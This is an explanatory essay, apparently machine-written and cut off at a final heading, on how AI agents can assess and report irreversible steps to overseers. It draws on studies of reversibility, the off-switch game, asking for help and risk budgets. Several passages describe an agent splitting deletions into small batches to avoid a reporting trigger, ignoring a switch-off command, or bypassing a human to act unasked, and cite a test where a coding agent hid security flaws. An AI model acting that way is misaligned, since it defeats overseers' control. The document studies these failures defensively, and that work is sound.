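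On any given day, a lower trigger misses fewer faults but gives more false alarms. If the agent had to decide on day 5, a trigger of 6 would cut the chance of missing a fault from 22% to 7% and raise the chance of a false alarm from 13% to 38%. This is probably better for the company, because a false alarm wastes $20,000 on hosting, whereas a missed fault costs $430,000 more than extending the hosting would have. If one move in ten is faulty, the lower trigger reduces the expected cost of errors from $11,900 to $9,800. But the people who pay for the hosting may not be the ones who would have to rebuild the records, so the two groups may disagree about the trigger.

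### What a decade of use has taught

In a 2024 review of 238 papers on adaptive pathways, Haasnoot and colleagues found applications in many countries, most often for coasts, agriculture and water. They also looked at whether the method had changed any decisions, but for this they relied mostly on planning documents and their own experience, and two of them had helped write the 2013 paper. Their findings on this question are therefore closer to informed testimony than to the results of a test, which would be hard to run because a region can't follow two plans at once.

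In the cases they describe, people did use the maps to reconsider their plans. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, communities saw from a map that they could spread investments over time, which relieved their anxiety about having to do everything at once. In the Dutch programme, participants realised that they had been unknowingly favouring certain combinations of wider rivers and higher dikes, and that they had more options than they had thought.

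Sometimes people used the analysis to argue for less flexibility. For New Zealand's Hutt River, it showed that the authorities could make decisions one at a time. But residents wanted them to act in the near term to move people away from the river and give it more room. The money was available and might not be later, and acting now would end the uncertainty for the people affected. Their objection was reasonable because the map included floods but not the risk of losing funding. In another case, officials learned more about the uncertainty of sea-level rise and then used it to justify a fixed solution. They saw legal obstacles, had little experience with pathways and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.

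Pathways have been much harder to carry out in full than to draw, and the review found that few anywhere had been fully implemented. Most planning rules are written for a fixed plan, politicians are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about what they may build, and developers want quick returns. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) likewise finds that, after ten years of the method's use in New Zealand, concrete action ahead of climate impacts is still hard to achieve.

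Triggers are a particular weakness. Only 18 of the papers in the 2024 review identified indicators to watch, and 13 defined values that would start a response, mostly to generate pathways in a model. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the plans did not specify how agencies would meet their legal duties. Even the Delta Programme, which set up a group of ten experts to watch for signals, looked for trends and did not fix trigger values. When the group gave an early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme responded with more research and did not bring any measures forward. That may well have been the right response to a weak signal, but without a trigger agreed in advance, it is hard to tell whether the programme was being cautious or acting too slowly.

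People can also work around a trigger. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) describes a water company that required central approval for replacement parts above a certain price. Maintenance engineers avoided the paperwork by ordering the components of those parts separately. Repairs became easier and the system more reliable, but the parts cost more, and the central office lost the control it had wanted. An AI agent that has to report any single deletion above a certain size could avoid reporting by deleting records in small batches, even if it only meant to finish sooner. A trigger based on a plan's total effect would be harder to avoid.

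Hermans and colleagues also found that technical and political signposts need different people to interpret them. In the database example, the agent can count mismatched records itself, but someone at the company has to tell it if the merger becomes more likely.

The number of possible pathways grows very quickly with the number of measures. Ten measures can form almost ten million sequences of different lengths, including those that make no sense. Measures also affect each other's dates, and a choice in one region can change what works in the next. Haasnoot and colleagues noted in 2013 that the maps work best when a plan has one main objective. The IJsselmeer case had two objectives, but they could still describe the connection between them in words because there were only two flood measures.

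Planners now often begin with a rough map based on expert judgement and model only the most promising routes in detail. Some draw a simple map of the main choices, with more detailed maps beneath it. The 2024 review also advises checking first whether a map is needed, since it adds little when there is only one option or hardly any uncertainty. For the old database, a list of three dates is enough. A map becomes worthwhile when an agent's plan has many steps and some of them, like the format change on day 12, make another option close sooner.

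## What an AI agent can work out about its own plan

The dates in the database example depended on facts about individual steps, such as whether the old system could read the new record format. To write a useful option report, an agent has to know whether it can undo a step, which other steps rely on it, and what else the step might cause. Today's agents can compute some of this, mostly where someone has already written the facts down.

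### Can the agent undo the step?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five *reversibility classes*. Both work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, which developed the system they tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a record | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
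| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds a draft | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

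Before the agent uses a tool, the system looks up the tool's class, which can depend on the details of the request. It treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, and the agent can reach that record.
- The agent already has permission to write the earlier state back without anyone's help.
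- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only the hosting company could restore the data. A backup can't satisfy the third condition once the agent has sent a message.

The classes leave out how much recovery costs. If the company in the database example accepts rebuilt records as equivalent, both the switch to the new database and the deletion could count as R2, although the deletion costs ten times as much to reverse. The classes also apply only to actions, so they miss an option that expires on its own, as the old database does when its hosting ends.

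Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Many tools already carry hints from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The researchers found comparable hints for 481 tools and converted them into classes, which differed from their own labels for 118 tools, about a quarter of the 481. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 of these and a less cautious one for 33, including ten tools that the researchers had labelled R4 and the hints put in R0. No combination of hints produces R2, because the hints cannot show that an action can be reversed but doing so takes resources.

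These disagreements don't show which label is right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI help, and Sufi, the only reviewer, also used AI suggestions and approved most of them in batches. Even so, Sufi agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 tools and chose a higher class for 67 of the rest. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent change something without asking first, and Sufi moved 30 of them to a higher class. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where the company uses the tool.

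### When undoing a step destroys someone else's work

The two researchers also tried recovery methods on test files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, so a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

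A database test shows why this kind of damage is easy to miss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its own action by deleting the table, which also deleted the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. In Git, a system that tracks versions of files, the standard way to undo the agent's last saved change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's in place.

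A step can therefore start out reversible and stop being reversible when other people build on it. The agent has to estimate how long undoing the step will remain safe, just as it estimates when the old database will be too out of date to use. Before undoing a step, it also has to check whether anyone has made changes since.

The same action can have different results in different places. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a more elaborate editor. No single label for "close the tab" would have been correct in every case. Testing the undo on a copy, under the conditions in which the agent will work, gives better evidence than the label.

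### How far one failure spreads

A broken step also affects every later step that relies on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for the average number of steps an agent must recheck when one step fails. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of his investments. The formula itself is short enough to check by hand:

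expected steps to recheck = 1 + R/n

Here n is the number of steps in the plan, and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The 1 counts the broken step. If each step is equally likely to break, R/n is the average number of steps that depend on the broken one.

Suppose an agent moves the records of three departments, and each move has four steps: copy the records, check them, switch the department over and delete the old copy. If each of the 12 steps depends on the one before, a failure in the first affects all 12, and a failure in the last affects only that step. There are 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 pairs of steps in which one depends directly or indirectly on the other, so the agent has to recheck an average of 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 steps after a failure, including the step that failed.

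If the departments don't depend on each other, the plan is three separate chains of four steps. Each chain has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 dependent pairs, which makes 18 in total, so the average falls to 1 + 18/12 = 2.5.

| Structure of the 12 steps | Dependent pairs | Average to recheck | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 66 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Three chains of four | 18 | 2.5 | 4 |
| No dependencies | 0 | 1 | 1 |

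The average can hide a single point of failure. Suppose the three chains all rely on a thirteenth step, opening an account with the new host. The average rises only from 2.5 to 3.3, but if the account fails, the agent has to recheck all 13 steps. An overseer would probably care more about that step than about the average.

The formula gives an upper limit on the damage from one random failure, because later steps may still work if the agent can replace the broken step with another that has the same effect. The formula also counts the steps to recheck, whether or not the agent can repeat them. If a department's copy turns out to be faulty after the agent has deleted the original, checking the remaining steps won't bring the records back.

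To use the formula, an agent needs a record of which steps depend on which. Many traditional planning programs keep one. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe how these programs explain what each action contributes to a plan by using *causal links*, which connect an action to the later actions that need its effects. Language-model agents often write their plans as a list of sentences instead, and the order of a list is easy to mistake for dependence. An agent that moved the departments one after another might treat its list as one chain and report 6.5 when the correct figure was 2.5. If it overlooked the shared account, it would report too low a figure. Asking the agent to write down what each step needs would help, but someone would still have to check what it wrote.

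Tewari mainly examines whether, after a failure, an agent should repair its plan, make a new one or give up. In an earlier experiment that he cites, repairing a plan changed 8.9% of the actions in its first step, while planning again from scratch changed 66%. Tewari proves that as the effort of making a new plan falls toward zero, an agent that faces no penalty for changing its plan will replace it after every disturbance, as long as a new plan is still worth carrying out. This would be a problem for an overseer who has just approved the old plan based on an option report, since the new plan may close off different options. Tewari proposes giving the agent a penalty for each action it changes, with the size of the penalty reflecting how much other people rely on the plan.

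### How much delay a plan can absorb

Steps can also run late without failing. Researchers in automated planning often represent a schedule as a *simple temporal network*, a set of limits on the time between events. *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) uses such networks to compute a plan's *robustness envelope*, which is the durations, or rates of resource use, that the plan can tolerate.

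Suppose the agent has to run two tests on the new database, one after the other, before its report is due on day 17. It expects the first to take 5 days and the second 6, so it has 6 days to spare. Either test could overrun by 6 days if the other finishes on time. The envelope contains every pair of durations that add up to 17 days or less. An overseer could use the envelope to see which delays would make the report late, without needing to estimate how likely those delays are.

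Exact envelopes can take a great deal of computation, so *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2021) approximates them. A *decoupled* envelope gives each duration its own range, for example up to 8 days for the first test and up to 9 for the second. The agent can then monitor each test separately, although it would raise an unnecessary alarm if the first test took 4 days and the second took 12. In the paper's case study, agents that used such envelopes replanned significantly less often.

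A single figure for spare time is harder to interpret. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) describes a measure of flexibility based on the size of the set of schedules that still work. This has a similar weakness to counting options, because a large set helps little if the likely delays fall outside it. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) tested a fixed time allowance as task durations became more uncertain. With no uncertainty, every simulated run finished early. At the highest level tested, 40% finished early and 60% missed the deadline. An agent that reports "6 days to spare" should therefore also report how much its time estimates usually vary.

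### Planning on the average future

Some steps only sometimes lead to a point of no return, and whether a planner foresees this depends on how it predicts the future. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a *world model*, a program that has learned to predict what follows from an action. Designers often train these models to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards predicting the average of the possible outcomes.

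In their example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a patch of ice, or in 20 by taking a detour. If it crosses, half the time it falls through the ice and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. But the average of "safely across" and "fallen" is a state in between, which contains no sign of a fall and looks close to the goal.

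Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no amount of searching can fix this. They construct a second world in which crossing is always safe but leads to a state that looks identical to that average. The planner receives the same prediction in both worlds, so it must choose the same route in both. It loses 10 steps on average if it crosses in the dangerous world, and 10 if it takes the detour in the safe one. The planner can therefore avoid the irreversible outcome only by also avoiding safe crossings.

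The earlier database calculation averaged the costs of the two outcomes. A planner of the kind Chowdhury and colleagues describe would average the outcomes first and then consider the cost of that average. Suppose a sound database produces one mismatched record a day and a faulty one produces two. The average prediction is 1.1 mismatches a day, which is so close to the figure for a sound database that it gives the planner no reason to keep the old database.

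### Planning over several futures

The researchers' planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the time each would take to reach the goal. It counts a fall as losing the rest of the episode, however close to the goal the fall happens. The planner learns this from recorded episodes, because none of them includes a recovery from a fall.

On four simulated tasks where the irreversible hazard was the main difficulty, this planner succeeded in 91.4% of attempts. It succeeded in 70.1% when it predicted one future instead of eight, and in 63.4% when it predicted eight but scored them by how close they came to the goal, because an agent that has fallen near the goal still scores well. The agents in Bolt Unscrew had a similar problem when they removed boards from a level they could no longer win.

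The planner can also consider what it will learn on the way. In another example, two doors lead to the goal and one, chosen at random, is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps but brings the total down to 12. Chowdhury and colleagues show that planning for new information helps only if the information arrives before the irreversible outcome and could change what the agent does next. Waiting has quasi-option value under the same condition. In the ice example, planning for observations helps very little because there is no warning before the ice breaks.

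A planner that can detect a danger also needs to be able to find another route. In a task of pushing a block around a pit, the new planner succeeded in only 13.5% of attempts, compared with 37.5% for the standard planner, which pushed the block straight across. The new planner looked only a short way ahead and rarely completed the safe route.

All of these were simulated control tasks, and none of the planners was a language model. A language-model agent can easily describe several futures, but it may not describe them in proportion to how likely they are. The researchers' planner learned those proportions from thousands of recorded episodes. Few companies have records of that many similar database moves, so most companies' agents may have to fall back on reporting thresholds.

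### Side effects the agent doesn't know about

A planner can only sample futures its model allows for, and business software often reacts to an action in ways the agent never sees. Gupta, Li and colleagues at the company Skyfall AI tested this in *World of Workflows* (2026), using a copy of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other records. Their test system contained more than 4,000 automatic rules, and in one logged example a single action led to 88 recorded changes in four tables.

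In one of their cases, a hidden rule lowers an employee's security clearance when the employee has more than three items of equipment. Another rule takes away any item that requires a higher clearance than the employee has. An agent that assigns a fourth item may therefore be unable to assign a restricted one later. Both assignments return a success message, so the agent has no reason to suspect a problem.

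The agents completed 22% to 38% of 50 longer tasks, depending on the model, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When the researchers showed them a log of every change in the database, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking one. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a much stronger model can't work out a company's private rule from a success message that doesn't mention it.

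An agent can sometimes look the rules up. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which database entries an action would change. Each score was the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes that were predicted, actually happened, or both. Leading models scored about 10% without the rules, about 30% when they had to find the rules themselves, and about 40% when the researchers supplied the relevant ones. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes the software they used.

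Learning from past actions was less reliable. One model trained on records of earlier changes scored 92% on systems similar to those in its training data, but only about 41% on unfamiliar ones, even when it was given the rules. Companies also keep changing their rules, so an agent that predicted side effects correctly last year may be wrong today.

Looking up the rules also has limits. The agent may not have permission to read them. When several rules conflict, the outcome can depend on the order in which the software applies them, which the agent can't fully work out from the rules alone. Baier and colleagues list side effects that are missing from a planner's model as an open problem in explaining plans. The agent can still report which rules it was unable to read, even though it can't report an option that it doesn't know it is closing.

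Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents try small actions to discover how a system responds. For the database, the agent could convert ten test records to the new format before day 12 and see whether the old system still opens them. But on a live system, even a small trial can trigger the hidden rules the agent is looking for. Testing on a separate copy of the system is safer, if the company has kept the copy's rules up to date.

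## When a report is worth interrupting the overseer

An agent that knows what its plan closes off still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Every message takes some of the overseer's time, and the agent may have to wait for a reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this choice as a case of the *value of information*, an idea it traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. On this view, a report is worth sending when:

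chance that it changes the decision × gain from the change > cost in attention and delay

### The value of asking about the database

Suppose the agent estimates a 4% chance of a fault in the new database. Deleting the old one then costs $500,000 × 0.04 = $20,000 on average, and keeping it for a month costs $20,000 + $50,000 × 0.04 = $22,000, so deletion looks slightly better.

But there is a 10% chance that the overseer knows of a coming surge in traffic, which would raise the chance of a fault to 30%. The agent's 4% estimate averages both cases, so the chance of a fault without a surge is about 1.1%.

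| | Probability | Cost of deleting | Cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surge is coming | 10% | 150 | 35 |
| No surge is coming | 90% | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Average | | 20 | 22 |

If the agent asks, the company can keep the database when a surge is coming and delete it otherwise. The average cost is then 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 8.5. Asking is worth 11.5, or $11,500, even though the agent's calculation favours deletion. The rule above gives the same figure, because the answer has a 10% chance of changing the decision, which would save 115.

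If the overseer takes three days to answer, the extra storage costs about 2, so asking is still clearly worthwhile. It wouldn't be if the chance of a surge were below about 1.7% (2 divided by 115).

High stakes alone don't justify a question. If the surge raised the chance of a fault only to 4%, deletion would still be the better choice, so the answer wouldn't change the decision. A question is also wasteful if the agent could find the answer itself, for example in the company's sales calendar. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore penalizes a question for the interruption and for the effort of reading it, and adds another penalty if the answer is unlikely to be useful.

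A common alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a set level. With a 95% threshold, this agent would not ask, because it is 96% confident in the new database. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the value of asking instead. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, considers the possible answers to a question, and estimates how much each would improve its choice. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The tasks included guessing games and online shopping, where it is fairly easy to list what the user might want.

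### When the agent can't foresee the answer

An agent that never considers a surge will assign no value to asking about one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can consult a mentor in a world where some mistakes are irreparable. They proved that in general the agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe as the mentor in the long run.

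*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to perform well. Its agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met before, on the assumption that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. Such an agent would therefore ask often during its first database move, but would rarely need to after a thousand similar moves.

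*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) suggests a rule that doesn't require guessing what the overseer knows. The agent asks before taking any action that it might, in the worst case, be unable to reverse at an acceptable cost. If the company set that limit at 100, the agent would have to ask before deleting the database, since rebuilding it costs 500. This rule will produce some questions with obvious answers, so it seems best as a backstop for steps that could be expensive to reverse. The agent can use the value-of-asking calculation for the rest.

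### The off-switch game

The same reasoning explains why an agent might let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to help a human but is unsure of U, the value the human would place on a certain action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

A human who knows U and never errs will allow the action only if U is positive. Proposing it is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

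Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ has the same form as the quasi-option value, with the human's decision as the news, so it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the database, U is the saving from deleting it instead of keeping it, which is 15 with 90% probability and −115 with 10% probability. The first term is 13.5 and the second is 2, so Δ is again 11.5.

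Deferring becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more certain of what the overseer wants, or as the overseer makes more mistakes. The table shows both effects for the database, before subtracting the loss from delay and assuming that the overseer is equally likely to answer wrongly with or without a surge.

| Chance of a surge | Overseer never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time |
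|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 5.8 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| 1% | 1.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 |

A negative figure means that the company would do better if the agent simply deleted the database. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

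Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. A robot that is certain of an action's value expects to lose value by deferring if there is any chance that the human will wrongly overrule it. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the off-switch game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

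The obvious danger is an agent that is certain and wrong. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reply by Carey, who wants systems to obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. Ideally, obedience would depend on one small, verified module working properly, rather than on the system having the right beliefs about its goal. Making the agent doubt everything wouldn't solve the problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Carey's argument supports giving the agent a few fixed rules for reporting lost options, which apply however confident it is.

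The original game also has only one round and assumes that answering takes the human no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax both assumptions. If answering does take time or effort, the best agent will sometimes act without asking, which they consider desirable. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. But if the agent asks fewer questions by asking about longer plans, people will make more mistakes in judging those plans.

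With more rounds, the agent may also ignore an order to switch off. Suppose its first proposal is bad but its second would be good. If the human can only say "go ahead" or "switch off", the agent does better by ignoring "switch off" and making the second proposal. Freedman and Gleave remove this conflict by letting the human also say "wait". An option report should similarly let the overseer reject one step without cancelling the whole task.

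Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained language models to make this trade-off. One model chose whether to act or ask, while another played the human and chose whether to trust or intervene. Their shared reward penalised harm, as well as every question and intervention. In scenarios they had not trained on, the first model asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that models can learn to ask selectively when designers have labelled the risks for training, but not that they would recognise unlabelled risks or that real people would respond as the second model did.

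### When each side knows something different

So far, the overseer has only needed to know facts that the agent lacked, but often the agent also knows something the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

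| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "may I run it?" without describing the code, the human's best policy is to say yes only on the new version, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. An assistant that fully shares the human's goal therefore has a reason to bypass the human.

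That reason disappears if the assistant says which code it has. The human can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This strongly favors an option report over a bare approval prompt, because it lets the overseer combine the agent's evidence with their own. In the database example, the agent would report the number of mismatched records, and the overseer would know about the surge.

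But a little more communication is not always enough. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one extra possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Their guarantee that the assistant can always defer holds only if it can communicate everything it has observed.

### Penalties that replace a question

Instead of making the agent ask, designers can penalise it for lost options, as in attainable utility preservation. In the database example, deleting costs the company 20 on average and not deleting costs 22, so any penalty above 2 would stop the deletion. Asking and waiting three days would cost about 10.5. The penalised agent can't find out whether a surge is coming, so it is cautious in both cases.

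Someone also has to set the penalty's weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each available action and a safe fallback. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, multiplied by a weight λ. After each action, λ changes:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

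The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets how fast λ moves. If the target is 5% and η is 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, a rate of one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that someone observes every loss, that the fallback is harmless, and that the overseers' scores distinguish the fallback from every other action.

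One test of this used 300 real software problems. In about half of them, a coding agent was told to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the selected solutions contained a planted flaw, compared with 55% when the agent chose freely. But the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, only a little above the 12% from always using the fallback.

The method learns from harm that has already happened, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. When a company moves its main database once, there is no series of losses for the method to learn from, and neither deleting nor keeping the old database is a harmless fallback. An option report can help with a single decision like this because the overseer can correct the agent before any loss occurs.

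### Stopping when something is missing

*Abstention* means the agent pauses because it isn't yet entitled to take the next step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give three reasons to pause: a required detail is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, or nobody has authorised this particular action. The agent then asks for the detail, runs one limited check or hands the decision to a person.

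Tests of the idea covered 144 simulated scenarios and seven models. When a separate program checked each action before it ran, the agent stopped in 87.5–91% of hazardous scenarios, depending on the model, up from 51–80% without the program. Between 75% and 92% of authorised actions still went through. Instructing the model to be careful worked much less reliably. GPT-4o completed 79% of authorised actions without the instruction and 4% with it. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

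Someone has to specify each tool's requirements for the checks, which is a serious burden when a company has hundreds of tools. The checks can also all pass when a plan is bad. The agent may have every detail it needs to delete the old database, a successful test of the new one, and the overseer's explicit permission from last week. But the overseer gave that permission without knowing that deletion would remove the easy way to switch back, and has since heard about the surge. An option report would connect these two facts before the agent acted.

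### Why small steps need a running total

Each of these checks can approve a step that is harmless alone but dangerous combined with others. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents for a company that could tolerate 250,000 dollars of exposure to unrecoverable losses a day. Each agent could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but their combined exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit.

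Their remedy is a shared account. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents' control estimates how much money the company could fail to recover and charges that amount to the account. It refuses any purchase that would push the total over the limit. This kept every run within the limit, even when one large order was split into many small ones. A simpler safeguard that halted the fleet once losses reached the limit worked less well. When losses were reported late, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

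The shared account also blocked a lot of useful work, allowing only 14% of the purchases in the rush. An overseer might want to raise the limit or choose which purchases to make, and a report could show what each purchase would commit the company to.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a similar budget for military agents. Each tool use gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and seek renewed authority. In Sahoo's hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a shared limit of 25, so the group may have to stop before all the drones reach their own limits. The agents must also show their planned actions in advance, with the expected effect on the budget, which is close to an option report. Sahoo illustrates the system with this scenario but does not test it.

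Adding up scores can mislead, however. Ten small edits scored at 0.1 each use as much of the budget as one deletion scored at 1, but they may do far less damage. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility doesn't replace judgements about severity or authorisation, so a sum of such scores doesn't measure harm.

Probabilities don't just add up either. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster. Adding the chances gives 100%. If the steps fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all rely on the same assumption and fail together, the chance is 1%, but all 100 disasters would happen at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that their account could also underestimate losses when it treated purchases with a common cause as independent.

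Two steps can also close the same option. In the database example, the format change on day 12 and the deletion of the old database would each raise the cost of going back from 50 to 500. Scored separately, they seem to add 900 to the possible cost, but together they still raise it only from 50 to 500, so the true figure is 450. Undercounting is more dangerous. If the company has two good copies of its records, deleting either one alone adds almost nothing to the possible cost. An agent that scores each deletion as if the other copy will remain can delete both and report a total near zero.

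A better way to keep the running total is to compare the options open now with those open when the overseer last approved the plan. The agent redoes the full comparison before each important step, so it counts a loss shared by several steps only once and notices when a step would remove the last copy of an option. When the total reaches the limit, the agent should send the overseer the comparison along with the score, because a commander who reads only "5.0 of 5.0 used" has little basis for deciding whether to authorise more.

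## What the report should say

Airline pilots already send a message much like an option report. Since November 2012, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has required pilots to declare "minimum fuel" to air traffic controllers when they have committed to landing at one airport and any change to the route or timing that controllers have cleared might leave them with less than their *final reserve*. This is the fuel that should still be in the tanks on landing, often enough for 30 minutes of flight. IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, explains that the agency set the standard because the phrase had meant different things around the world and pilots had no standard way to say that they would land with less than their reserve.

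The pilot gives only the flight's call sign and the words "minimum fuel". *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, sets out the rules for what follows. The controller must reply with the expected delay, if any, or the distance left to fly, and must tell the pilot if either increases, but doesn't have to let the flight land ahead of others. The call is a "statement of fact" and not an emergency, because the flight will land with its reserve intact if nothing changes. If the pilot later calculates that the plane will land with less than the reserve even at the nearest safe airport, the pilot makes a separate call, "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel".

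### When a pilot has to make the call

In an example from the regulator's guidance for airlines, the CAA's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.185 Fuel scheme*, controllers tell a crew to expect a 25-minute wait in a holding pattern near its destination. Besides the fuel it needs for the approach, the plane has enough for 62 minutes: 7 for contingencies, 25 to reach an alternative airport, and 30 as its final reserve.

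| Minutes spent waiting | Fuel on landing at the destination | Fuel on landing at the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 7 | 55 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 25 | 37 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 32 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

After 7 minutes, the crew has to leave for the alternate airport or give up that option. The weather is good, so staying is reasonable, but the crew must then declare minimum fuel. If the wait lasts 25 minutes as expected, the plane lands with 7 minutes of fuel above its reserve. Controllers therefore learn about the problem 25 minutes before the plane would start using the reserve.

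A pilot does not have to declare minimum fuel just because the flight is committed to one airport. In another of the CAA's examples, a flight has no alternative airport left but expects to land with 15 minutes of fuel above its reserve. Controllers then change the runway, which adds 12 minutes to the flight. With only 3 minutes to spare, the pilot should declare minimum fuel.

An option report has to come earlier than a pilot's "minimum fuel" call, because by then the plane can no longer reach other airports. It is more like the pilot's earlier question to controllers about how long the delay will be, asked while the plane can still divert. In the holding example, the crew had 7 minutes in which the answer could change its decision. The overseer also needs more than two words, because it approves the agent's plan, whereas controllers don't approve a pilot's.

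### Avianca 52

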